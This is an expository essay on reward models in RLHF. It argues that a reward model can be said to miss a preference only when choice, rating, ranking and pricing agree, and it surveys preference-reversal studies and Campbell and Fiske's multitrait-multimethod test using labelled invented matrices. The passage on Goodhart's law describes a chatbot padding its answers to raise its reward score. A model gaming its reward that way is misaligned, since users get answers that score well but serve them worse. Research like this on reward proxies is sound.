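# Agreement across elicitation methods as a test of whether a preference exists for a reward model to miss

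## Why it is unclear what a reward model could miss

A reward model is a program that scores the outputs of another AI system, such as a chatbot. It learns from judgments, usually people's judgments about which of two outputs is better, and developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score well. When the chatbot turns out badly, a common diagnosis is that the reward model failed to capture what people prefer. This assumes that people had a preference before anyone asked. Psychologists have had reason to doubt that since around 1970, because the same person will often favor one option when choosing between two and the other when naming a price for each. One proposal is to ask in several ways, treat agreement among the answers as evidence that a preference already existed, and say that a reward model missed a preference only when the answers agree.

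### From judgments to scores

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preference data and train a reward model on it. Third, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert says that much of what RLHF contributes is style and tone, where people's preferences are subtle and hard to quantify.

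The judgments usually come in pairs. A labeler reads two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The reward model gives each response a number, and the standard link between the numbers and the picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the two scores, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeler picks A over B. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the labeler picks A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's actual pick. If the labeler picked A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the labeler picked B, the penalty is about 1.31,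 and training makes a larger correction, which narrows the gap. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the picks.

The formula does not represent what produced the picks, so different causes can lead to the same fitted scores. A gap of 1 fits a group in which 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. It also fits a hundred people who each waver and would pick A about three times in four, or a hundred who had no view of either response until the labeling task required one, and whom some feature of the screen tipped toward A.

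Optimizing such a score is a known hazard. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control, and the popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose labelers tend to pick longer answers because the longer answers in the sample happen to be more complete. The reward model learns, in part, that length is good. This does little damage as long as the chatbot writes the way it did in the sample. But when further training raises the score, padding may be the easiest way to raise it, and the chatbot ends up giving answers that score well but that nobody wants. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF and attributes over-optimization to the reward signal being "at best a proxy objective", that is, a measurable quantity that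 developers optimize in place of what they want.

A reward model misses, in the sense used here, when it ranks two options opposite to the preference it should track, which assumes that such a preference exists. Few people would doubt this for padding, since it is hard to think of any way of asking that would lead people to say they like it. Other cases are less clear. *Position*, a paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) on whether RLHF labels are preferences at all, describes a labeler who rated the same exchange, a user's hello and the chatbot's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A reward model has to give that exchange some score, and it is difficult to say what would make the score wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues complain that researchers have put great effort into combining different people's labels and little into first asking whether those labels reflect preferences.

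### Four ways of asking

An elicitation method is a way of asking for a preference. Four methods matter most here, and one example can illustrate them all. A woman planning a weekend away has found five places to stay, including a cabin on a lake and a flat in the middle of a city.

If a friend asks her which of the two she would book (choice), she says the cabin. If the friend shows her the places one at a time and asks for a mark out of ten (rating), she gives the cabin 8 and the flat 7. If asked to put all five in order (ranking), she places the cabin second and the flat third. But if asked the most she would pay for a weekend in each (willingness to pay), she says 200 dollars for the cabin and 260 for the flat.

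Each method gives an order of the two places, even though choice produces a pick and willingness to pay produces a sum of money. Her choice, rating and ranking put the cabin first, but her willingness to pay puts the flat first. If the friend books the flat for her as a surprise, it is unclear whether he has got her preference wrong.

All four elicitation methods have counterparts among the feedback formats used to train reward models. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes choices between two responses. The two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examine consist of ratings. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labelers ranked responses and also typed in how much they would hypothetically pay to move from the worse response to the better one. Whether these formats agree has to be tested. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that how closely people's stated priorities match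 what they reward in AI responses depends on what the researchers measure.

Theories of rational choice require procedure invariance, which Slovic's 1995 review *The Construction of Preference* describes as the requirement that equivalent elicitation methods yield the same preference order. Slovic borrows a comparison with finding the heavier of two objects, which one can do by setting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each in turn on a sliding scale. Everyone expects both instruments to give the same result. Choice resembles the pan balance, while rating and pricing resemble the sliding scale. The requirement concerns only order, so a cabin can be worth 8 on one scale and 200 on another without violating it. The example violates it because the flat ranks above the cabin when priced and below it by every other method. Slovic notes that without procedure invariance, a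 person's preferences cannot be represented as maximizing a single quantity.

### The reversal experiments

The best-known violations come from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tried to construct pairs of bets for which people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They had noticed in earlier work that people's choices depended mainly on the probabilities in a bet, while their prices depended mainly on the sums of money. So they paired a bet very likely to win a little with a bet that might win a lot. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same amount, $3.95 and $3.94.

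In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates went through the pairs, picked the bet they would rather play and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. They were told that they owned a ticket to play each bet, and they gave the lowest price at which they would sell it. The second experiment used 49 pairs, and participants gave buying prices instead, the most they would pay to play each bet. In the third, 14 students received long individual instructions, saw everything three times, heard their earlier answers read back before giving a final one, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money.

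People chose the safer bet about half the time. Having chosen it, they very often put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite mismatch, choosing the long shot and pricing the safer bet higher, was much less common. These shares follow from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic printed:

| Experiment | People | Price asked for | Stakes | Safer bet chosen, long shot priced higher | Long shot chosen, safer bet priced higher |
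|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% of such choices | 6% of such choices |
| Second | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students (73 percent) reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. On a four-point scale of strength, choices of the safer bet that people later contradicted averaged 3.10 and those they later confirmed averaged 3.06, so they were not indifferent between the bets and answering at random. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried to fit a model in which each person has one true preference order and makes occasional errors, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing, but it could not reproduce the lopsided pattern of reversals in any of the three experiments.

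Some participants stood by both answers. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had three times chosen a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600. He had also priced the first bet at 400 each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. Yet a person who acts on such answers is easy to exploit. If he pays 550 points for the long shot, swaps it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and sells that for 400, he has lost 150 points and has no bet left. The experimenters interviewed 11 students from the third experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about a loop of this kind, called a "money pump", and two refused to change. It is unclear whether the nine who changed were correcting a misreport or making up their minds for the first time.

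Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same effect when they repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic recounts that in one typical pair of bets, 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran a study that openly aimed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including the possibility that people had behaved oddly because psychologists ran the earlier experiments. They paid special incentives, let people declare themselves indifferent, controlled for task order and bargaining habits, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals remained. Experimenters eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but such a procedure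 could just as easily teach people a consistent order of preferences as reveal one they already had.

The effect also appears in choices that don't involve gambles. In one study that Slovic reviews, people chose between two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Two thirds chose the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4 percent would have chosen the program that saved more lives. In another study, 41 percent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

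In the newest reassessment, *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about what the gambling data prove. They point out that a person with a perfectly stable leaning toward the safer bet might show it 90 percent of the time when choosing and 55 percent of the time when pricing, simply because pricing is the noisier task. After allowing for such noise and for differences between people, they found that 80 to 90 percent of several hundred experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences. However, this test is weak because it uses only group percentages. Where the same people had both chosen and priced, and under stronger assumptions about the shape of the noise, they rejected stability in roughly 80 percent of 84 groupings of the data. Choices looked more cautious than prices in about half the groupings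 and less cautious in the rest, so the deviations had no consistent direction. The violations therefore look real, but the gap between group averages is poor evidence for them, and any rejection of stability may reflect wrong assumptions about noise rather than an unstable preference.

### Preferences formed in the answering

Researchers have drawn two different conclusions. O'Donoghue and colleagues observe that some economists think a preference exists and that choices, prices or both measure it badly. Psychologists in Slovic's tradition have gone further and concluded that preferences are often constructed, meaning that a person forms them while answering the question rather than recalling them. On this view, the student worked out an answer twice, with different considerations in mind each time, rather than misreading an existing ranking of bets under one of the two methods.

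Slovic opens his review with a story about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that values exist, like body temperature, and that people report them as well as they can, possibly with bias. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, and Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence favored his view.

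A reward model trained on the students' choices would tend to score the safer bet higher, while one trained on their selling prices would tend to score the long shot higher. Each would be wrong by the other's standard. Deciding which one has missed the preference requires a reason to treat one method as the true measure. Some economists treat choice that way. Slovic does not, and warns that describing the long shot as overpriced relative to choice does not make choice the true preference. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology. On that analogy, a method can build a preference badly, but there is no preference already there for it to overlook.

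Few people hold that all preferences are constructed, or that none are. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff laid out a range of positions in 1991. At one end, people have settled values on every question, and an interviewer only has to ask carefully. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, describes something close to this as an article of faith among people who study judgment, who regard their questions as neutral tools. At the other end, people have only a few basic values and derive more specific ones as needed. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic lean towards this view in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012), arguing that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they build particular preferences out of more basic values. On the positions in between, people have settled views about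 some things, presumably the familiar ones, and improvise about the rest.

It seems sensible to start by assuming that labelers have stable preferences for a reward model to learn in some cases but not others. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that labelers probably have such preferences when one response is clearly better than another, but doubt it more for judgments of political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support. This distinction is of little practical use until someone can tell the two kinds of case apart.

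### The proposal

The proposal is to test whether a person had a preference before being asked by asking in more than one way. If the person puts two options in the same order whether choosing, rating, ranking or naming a price, that agreement counts as evidence that the preference existed before the questions. If the order changes with the method, that evidence is lacking. Under this proposal, a reward model can be said to miss a preference only when the methods agree.

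Lambert's book contains two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other is warm, calls the reaction normal and suggests a single practice run. Suppose a reward model scores the blunt reply higher, but the user picks the warm reply in a side-by-side comparison, rates it higher when each appears alone, ranks it higher in a longer list and would pay more for it. Under the proposal, critics could then claim that the reward model missed what this user prefers. If the user would instead pay more for the blunt reply, the score would still contradict most of the user's answers but match one of them, and critics could not yet call it a miss. The user might still have a preference that one of the methods distorted, because the proposal restricts only what critics may claim on the evidence they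 have.

No published work seems to state this full proposal, which combines ideas from three fields. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, contributes the idea that a trait should show up under different methods of measuring it, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned into a formal test in 1959. Behavioral economics contributes evidence of preference reversals, which give reason to ask whether a preference existed at all. Agreement and reversals sometimes appear together, as in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), which found that people's dollar answers on public issues correlate highly with other measures of the same attitude, yet produce preference reversals. Reward learning contributes the idea of the reward model as a proxy and the worry about optimizing it.

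Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to combining all three. They hold that a genuine preference should appear consistently under equivalent measurement conditions, and they apply this idea to RLHF data. Their checks vary the occasion, wording, presentation order and choice of related items, but do not compare choice with rating, ranking and price. They use the results to decide which labels should count in training, and give no rule for when a finished reward model has missed a preference.

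## The multitrait-multimethod test

Two methods can agree for reasons unrelated to the response being judged. A rater who reacts strongly to everything, for example, may give any response a high mark and also offer a lot of money for it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check for this. In their field, personality and ability testing, a trait is a characteristic on which people differ, such as assertiveness, and a method is a way of measuring it, such as a questionnaire or ratings by colleagues. The researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts the correlations between all the scores in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, in this case across people.

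### Why one trait and one method are not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much each of 200 raters values brevity in a chatbot's responses. She shows them pairs of responses that differ only in length, asks them to mark each response out of ten, and scores each rater by the average gap between the short response's mark and the long one's. One rater's average gap is 4 points and another's is 1. The first may care more about brevity, or he may just use the whole scale while the second gives everything a 6 or a 7.

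Campbell and Fiske describe every measure as a "trait-method unit", because a score depends both on what the question is about and on how the researcher asks it. Variation that comes from how the researcher asks is called method variance. Repeating the ratings would not expose it, since a rater who uses the whole scale today will probably use it next week. A second method might expose it, such as a straight choice between two responses, which involves no scale. If the raters with large gaps also choose the shorter response more often, scale habits cannot fully explain their scores. Campbell and Fiske compare a single measure to looking at the Ames room, a distorted room built as an illusion, with one eye from a fixed spot. Countless rooms of different shapes would produce the same image on the retina, and a second viewpoint rules most of them out.

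The researcher also needs a second trait. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He attributed this to a halo effect, in which a general impression colors every rating, but he had only common sense as a basis for judging 0.63 too high. A high correlation between two measures can come from similar traits or from a shared method, and Campbell and Fiske argue that separating these explanations takes several traits as well as several methods. A second trait also tests the researcher's label. "One cannot define without implying distinctions," they write. Someone who says she is measuring a taste for brevity implies that it differs from, say, a general liking for good answers.

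### The four kinds of entry

So the researcher adds accuracy as a second trait, using pairs of responses that are equally long but not equally accurate, and she measures both traits by three methods. For choice, a rater's score is the share of pairs in which he picks the shorter or the more accurate response. For rating, it is the average gap in marks. For willingness to pay, it is the average sum he would pay to swap the long response for the short one, or the less accurate for the more accurate. Each rater ends up with six scores. Here is an invented matrix for them:

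| | Choice: brevity | Choice: accuracy | Rating: brevity | Rating: accuracy | Pay: brevity | Pay: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: brevity | (0.73) | | | | | |
| Choice: accuracy | 0.20 | (0.58) | | | | |
| Rating: brevity | *0.56* | 0.10 | (0.74) | | | |
| Rating: accuracy | 0.13 | *0.56* | 0.36 | (0.89) | | |
| Pay: brevity | *0.48* | 0.08 | *0.42* | 0.10 | (0.61) | |
| Pay: accuracy | 0.10 | *0.42* | 0.08 | *0.48* | 0.32 | (0.61) |

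The numbers fall into four kinds, for which Campbell and Fiske have forbidding names. "Mono" means same and "hetero" means different.

| Name | Trait | Method | Position | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | Same | Same | The main diagonal, in parentheses | 0.58 to 0.89 |
| Monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | Same | Different | The diagonal of each block where two methods meet, in italics | 0.42 to 0.56 |
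| Heterotrait-monomethod | Different | Same | Just below the main diagonal, within one method | 0.20, 0.36, 0.32 |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod | Different | Different | On either side of each validity diagonal | 0.08 to 0.13 |

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. There is no sharp line between the two. Asking the same rating question twice within five minutes clearly tests reliability, while comparing ratings with prices comes closer to testing validity.

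### The criteria

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Its one criterion is that the validity values should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to make further study worthwhile. With 200 raters, a correlation above about 0.14 is significant at the 5 percent level. The smallest validity value in the example is 0.42, so the three methods converge on both traits.

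The remaining criteria concern discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of supposedly different traits not agree too strongly. The first is that each validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. Accuracy by choice correlates 0.42 with accuracy by willingness to pay, which exceeds both comparison correlations, 0.08 (accuracy by choice with brevity by willingness to pay) and 0.10 (brevity by choice with accuracy by willingness to pay). The other five validity values meet this requirement just as easily. Campbell and Fiske admit that the requirement may seem too obvious to need stating, but add that published data often fail it.

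The next criterion is harder to satisfy. A measure should correlate more with a different method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measure of a different trait. Brevity measured by rating correlates 0.42 with brevity measured by willingness to pay. Brevity correlates with accuracy at 0.36 within the rating method and 0.32 within willingness to pay, so the matrix passes by a small margin. Even in the synthetic matrix Campbell and Fiske created for their own paper, only one of the three methods met this criterion, and they thought failure was probably typical of research on individual differences.

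Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher compares. Two traits are too few to form much of a pattern. The researcher can check only that all nine correlations between brevity and accuracy are weak and positive, which they are, although they are higher when the same method measures both traits. A third trait, such as politeness, would make the test stricter. If politeness correlated more strongly with accuracy than with brevity when people choose, it should also do so when they rate and when they name a price.

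On these numbers, the researcher has good grounds for saying that all three of her methods measure the same two distinct things.

### Agreement without discrimination

Now suppose that the study had come out differently. In this second matrix, the reliabilities and all six validity values are the same as before, and only the correlations between brevity and accuracy have changed:

| | Choice: brevity | Choice: accuracy | Rating: brevity | Rating: accuracy | Pay: brevity | Pay: accuracy |
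|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: brevity | (0.73) | | | | | |
| Choice: accuracy | 0.62 | (0.58) | | | | |
| Rating: brevity | *0.56* | 0.47 | (0.74) | | | |
| Rating: accuracy | 0.61 | *0.56* | 0.78 | (0.89) | | |
| Pay: brevity | *0.48* | 0.40 | *0.42* | 0.46 | (0.61) | |
| Pay: accuracy | 0.46 | *0.42* | 0.40 | *0.48* | 0.59 | (0.61) |

Convergent validity is unchanged. A researcher who had measured only brevity would have found correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 in both studies and could not have told the studies apart. But brevity by choice now correlates more with accuracy by rating (0.61) than with brevity by rating (0.56). Four of the six validity values are lower than a correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method, and the other two are higher by only 0.02. All six are lower than the correlations within a single method. When raters give marks, their brevity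 scores correlate 0.78 with their accuracy scores, which is higher than the reliability of the brevity scores.

The methods agree about something in the raters, but the researcher has no good reason to call it a taste for brevity. Perhaps some raters care about quality in general and want responses to be both short and accurate. Or perhaps some read every response closely and react to any difference, while others click through, and this shows up in all three methods. The matrix cannot distinguish between these explanations. Campbell and Fiske met the same difficulty in a study that measured mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61 percent of the systematic variation. That factor might have been real competence common to both fields, practice with multiple-choice tests, or willingness to try hard at them. Campbell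 and Fiske thought it would remain uninterpretable until someone used methods that differed more and traits that were less related.

Failures of this kind have led psychologists to abandon some concepts, or at least the tests for them. A well-known test of social intelligence had subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognizing people's mental states. These subtests correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, generally less than they correlated with subtests of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske call it the classic case of a test invalidated by correlating too highly with something else.

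Campbell and Fiske found strong method variance in nearly every dataset they examined. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another, but each rating correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. Among laboratory rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, but hunger on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box. The best data they could find came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who were rated on 22 traits by teammates, staff and themselves. Correlations between the three sources ranged from 0.46 to 0.71 for assertiveness, but only from 0.14 to 0.22 for unshakable poise.

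Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in AI evaluation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and asked whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models alike. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, as did knowledge benchmarks, but the two groups agreed with each other about as much, so they converge without discriminating. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared score format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). However, nobody designed these benchmarks to measure every concept in every format, as a proper matrix requires, and Desai and colleagues note that a single general ability may drive performance on many of them. Some concepts still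 passed the test. For example, refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones were clearly separate, and models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other.

### Correcting for unreliability

The correlations in a matrix also depend on noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error, so a reliability of 0.61 means that 39 percent of the variation is noise. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero. Two methods may therefore seem to disagree merely because one of them is imprecise, which is a real concern with prices, since people's valuations of the same thing tend to wander. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, a short methodological note, gives the standard correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

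$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between the two measures, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. In both invented matrices, brevity measured by rating correlates 0.42 with brevity measured by willingness to pay, and the reliabilities are 0.74 and 0.61. Dividing 0.42 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about 0.67, gives about 0.63, the correlation one would expect if both measures were free of random error.

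The correction matters most when reliabilities are low. If one method had a reliability of 0.3 and another 0.4, their observed correlation could not be expected to exceed about 0.35 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Someone who saw only the 0.35 might conclude that the methods measured two different preferences, or that no preference existed. The labeler whom Ghafouri and colleagues describe gave ratings too erratic to correlate strongly with any other measure.

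The correction has to apply to the whole matrix, since it also raises the correlations that count against validity. In the second matrix, the 0.78 between brevity and accuracy by rating becomes 0.96, which means the ratings barely distinguish the two traits. Poor estimates of reliability can also push a corrected value above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The correction removes only random error. A rater's habit of using the whole scale is consistent across occasions, so it counts as reliable variation and is not removed.

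### Splitting scores into trait, method and error

Later researchers wanted to know how much of a score came from the trait and how much from the method. Schmitt and Stults (1986), in *Methodology Review*, report early complaints that Campbell and Fiske gave no way to measure how fully a matrix met their criteria, and that the criteria rested on unstated assumptions, including that a method affects all traits equally.

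Subtracting average correlations gives a rough estimate of how much the method and the trait each contribute. In a 1980 study that Schmitt and Stults use as an example, five raters, who count as the methods, judged people on four aspects of job performance. Correlations between ratings that shared neither rater nor aspect averaged 0.29, which is the general level. Sharing a rater raised the average by 0.23, to 0.52, while sharing an aspect raised it by only 0.13, to 0.42. But these are averages over the whole matrix and could hide one good measure among several bad ones.

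Confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical technique that tests a proposed explanation of a set of correlations, treats each measure separately. In the usual model, each score is a sum of three parts:

$$x_{tm} = \lambda_{tm}T_t + \gamma_{tm}M_m + e_{tm}$$

The score $x_{tm}$ is a rater's result for trait $t$ by method $m$. $T_t$ is how strongly the rater has the trait, $M_m$ is how strongly the rater has the habits that the method brings out, and $e_{tm}$ is random error. The weights $\lambda_{tm}$ and $\gamma_{tm}$ are how much the trait and the method each contribute to the score. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* sets out this model and assumes that traits, methods and errors are uncorrelated. If the scores, traits and methods all have a variance of 1, the squared weights are the shares of the variation in scores that come from the trait and the method.

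Both invented matrices come from this model. The trait weights for choice, rating and willingness to pay are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for brevity and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 for accuracy. The method weights, in the same order, are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and the methods are uncorrelated. The matrices differ only in the correlation between the two traits, which is 0.2 in the first and 0.95 in the second. For brevity by rating, the trait accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the variation and the method for 0.5² = 0.25. Their sum, 0.74, is the reliability in the table, and the remaining 0.26 is error. Brevity by choice and brevity by rating share only the trait, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Brevity by rating and accuracy by rating also share a method, so their correlation in the first matrix is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.36.

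In the model for this example, rating and willingness to pay measure exactly the same taste for brevity. Their correlation is still only 0.63 after correcting for noise, because each measure also reflects habits specific to that method.

A researcher has to estimate the weights from the correlations, and often there is too little information to do so. Six measures yield 21 numbers (15 correlations and 6 variances). If the trait and method factors are all free to correlate, the model has 28 unknowns, so many different sets of weights would fit equally well. According to Schmitt and Stults, the smallest design that can test the full model has three traits and three methods, which gives 45 numbers for 42 unknowns. Even with enough numbers, rival explanations can be hard to separate. The high correlations throughout the second matrix, for example, might come from two nearly identical traits or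 from three methods that bring out similar habits. Estimates then become unstable, and the software may return impossible results, such as a negative error variance.

The general model usually fails to give a usable solution. Marsh and Bailey (1991), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted it to 255 matrices built from real data and 180 simulated ones, and got usable solutions for 24 percent and 22 percent of them, respectively. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* found problems in all but one of 18 published matrices. In a recent questionnaire study, *Adaptation and validation of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI) in Polish*, the full model again gave no proper solution.

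A simpler model drops the method factors and lets the leftover parts of measures that share a method correlate freely. Marsh and Bailey got usable solutions from it for 99 percent of the real matrices and 96 percent of the simulated ones, but the estimates in a usable solution may still be wrong. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh (1989) warned that alternative versions of the model tended to mask the symptoms, and questioned whether the so-called method factors mainly reflect the methods.

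### Returning to the correlations

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, propose making Campbell and Fiske's original comparisons with better statistics. They give each combination of a trait and a method its own factor, estimated from several questions, instead of fitting separate trait and method factors. The invented study would have six factors, one for brevity by choice, one for brevity by rating, and so on. The correlations among these factors are already free of random error, so they need no further correction. The researcher then tests whether the validity values exceed the comparison values by more than chance would allow. To the original paper's four criteria, Marsh and colleagues add a fifth, which checks that the average correlation among traits is similar from one method to the next.

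They test this on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, measuring five traits in each of five school subjects. One trait is self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject). Self-concept in mathematics correlates 0.51 with self-concept in physics, but only 0.35 with extrinsic motivation (motivation by outside rewards) in mathematics and 0.20 with extrinsic motivation in physics. Overall, the validity values, which are the correlations between measures of the same trait in different subjects, average 0.43. That is 0.28 higher than the average correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average between different traits in the same subject. So measures of the same trait agree across subjects, but only slightly more than measures of different traits agree within a subject.

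School subjects are not elicitation methods, so the example is better evidence that the procedure works than that such methods agree. Marsh and colleagues use it to argue that researchers should treat traits and methods alike in the matrix, because which one counts as the trait depends on the research question. The 0.51 supports self-concept as a trait that spans subjects and also counts against mathematics as a distinct area of motivation. Campbell and Fiske had already said that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure.

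The new approach no longer gives each measure its own trait and method weights. This seems a small loss for testing whether choice, rating and willingness to pay measure the same preference, because that test mainly depends on comparing correlations. The practical demands are moderate. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least two traits and two methods, preferably three or more questions per combination, and, as a conservative guideline, more than 200 people. The invented study would need a few more raters and at least 18 separate indicators from each.

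### Valid measures and existing traits

Campbell and Fiske designed the test to find out whether measures are valid. They say their paper is mainly about how adequately tests measure a construct (a characteristic that a theory proposes), not about whether the construct itself is adequate. Since no two methods are entirely independent, they thought that perhaps the most anyone could hope for was evidence that measures share something specific to a trait beyond what the methods have in common. They were willing to accept convergence between two clearly different methods as a minimum. Discrimination can never be fully established, because a measure that differs from every trait tried so far may still coincide with the next one.

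Campbell and Fiske also warned against reading too much into a failure of two methods to converge. Both methods may be inadequate, one may be measuring something else, or the trait may be "not a functional unity", so that the responses are specific to each method. The third explanation resembles what psychologists later said about constructed preferences, but poor convergence alone does not favor it over the other two.

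A researcher whose results pass the test, as in the first matrix, can say that her three methods measure the same taste for brevity and that it differs from a taste for accuracy. She needs a separate argument to say that the raters had this taste before she asked, because every number in the matrix comes from answers they gave after being asked.

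## What counts as the trait when the trait is a preference

In the brevity example, the trait was a taste that varied from rater to rater, and the correlations were calculated across 200 people. The complaint about the two replies to the panicking user instead concerned whether one person preferred one reply to the other. Before running the multitrait-multimethod test on preferences, a researcher has to decide which of these counts as the trait. She also has to decide whether to look for agreement across people, across options or between group averages, and whether the methods must agree on the strength of a preference or only on its direction. Depending on these decisions, the same answers can show near-perfect agreement or very little.

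### Weights, values and orders

Suppose that a user's liking for a reply is a weighted sum of its qualities:

$$v(A) = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how warm and how direct reply A is, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are how much the user cares about warmth and directness. The trait could be a weight such as $w_1$, the value $v(A)$ of one reply, or the order of two replies, meaning whether $v(A)$ is greater than $v(B)$.

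Two methods can agree about how much weight a user puts on a trait but disagree about which reply the user prefers, or the reverse. If a warm reply scores 8 for warmth and 3 for directness, a blunt reply scores 2 and 9, and the weights add up to 1, the user prefers the warm reply whenever the weight on warmth is above 0.5. If the user's choices imply a weight of 0.52 and the user's ratings imply 0.48, the methods nearly agree about the weight but disagree about which reply is better. If the implied weights are 0.6 and 0.9, they are far apart, but both methods imply that the user prefers the warm reply.

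A psychologist would naturally choose weights as the trait, since they describe a person and may hold across many options. Hadorn (1993), a physician who wanted to know how the public values health, calculated a weight for each of 599 people in New Jersey. They rated 16 health states that combined four levels of physical suffering with four levels of limits on daily activities. Each person's weight was the variation in their ratings due to suffering, divided by the variation due to suffering and activity limits together. The average was 0.51, so people as a group cared about the two almost equally.

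But weights are hard to measure well. Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues, in *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring how important an attribute is to people and found a lack of validity among them. They argue that different methods measure different dimensions of importance. When they re-examined existing research, methods aimed at the same dimension converged.

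A reward model also scores whole responses, so the weight it gives to any one trait has to be inferred from its scores. The claim that a reward model undervalues warmth is about a weight, and supporting it would require several methods to agree on how much people care about warmth. To support the claim that the model scored the wrong reply higher, the methods need to agree only on which reply people prefer.

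### A preference that everyone shares

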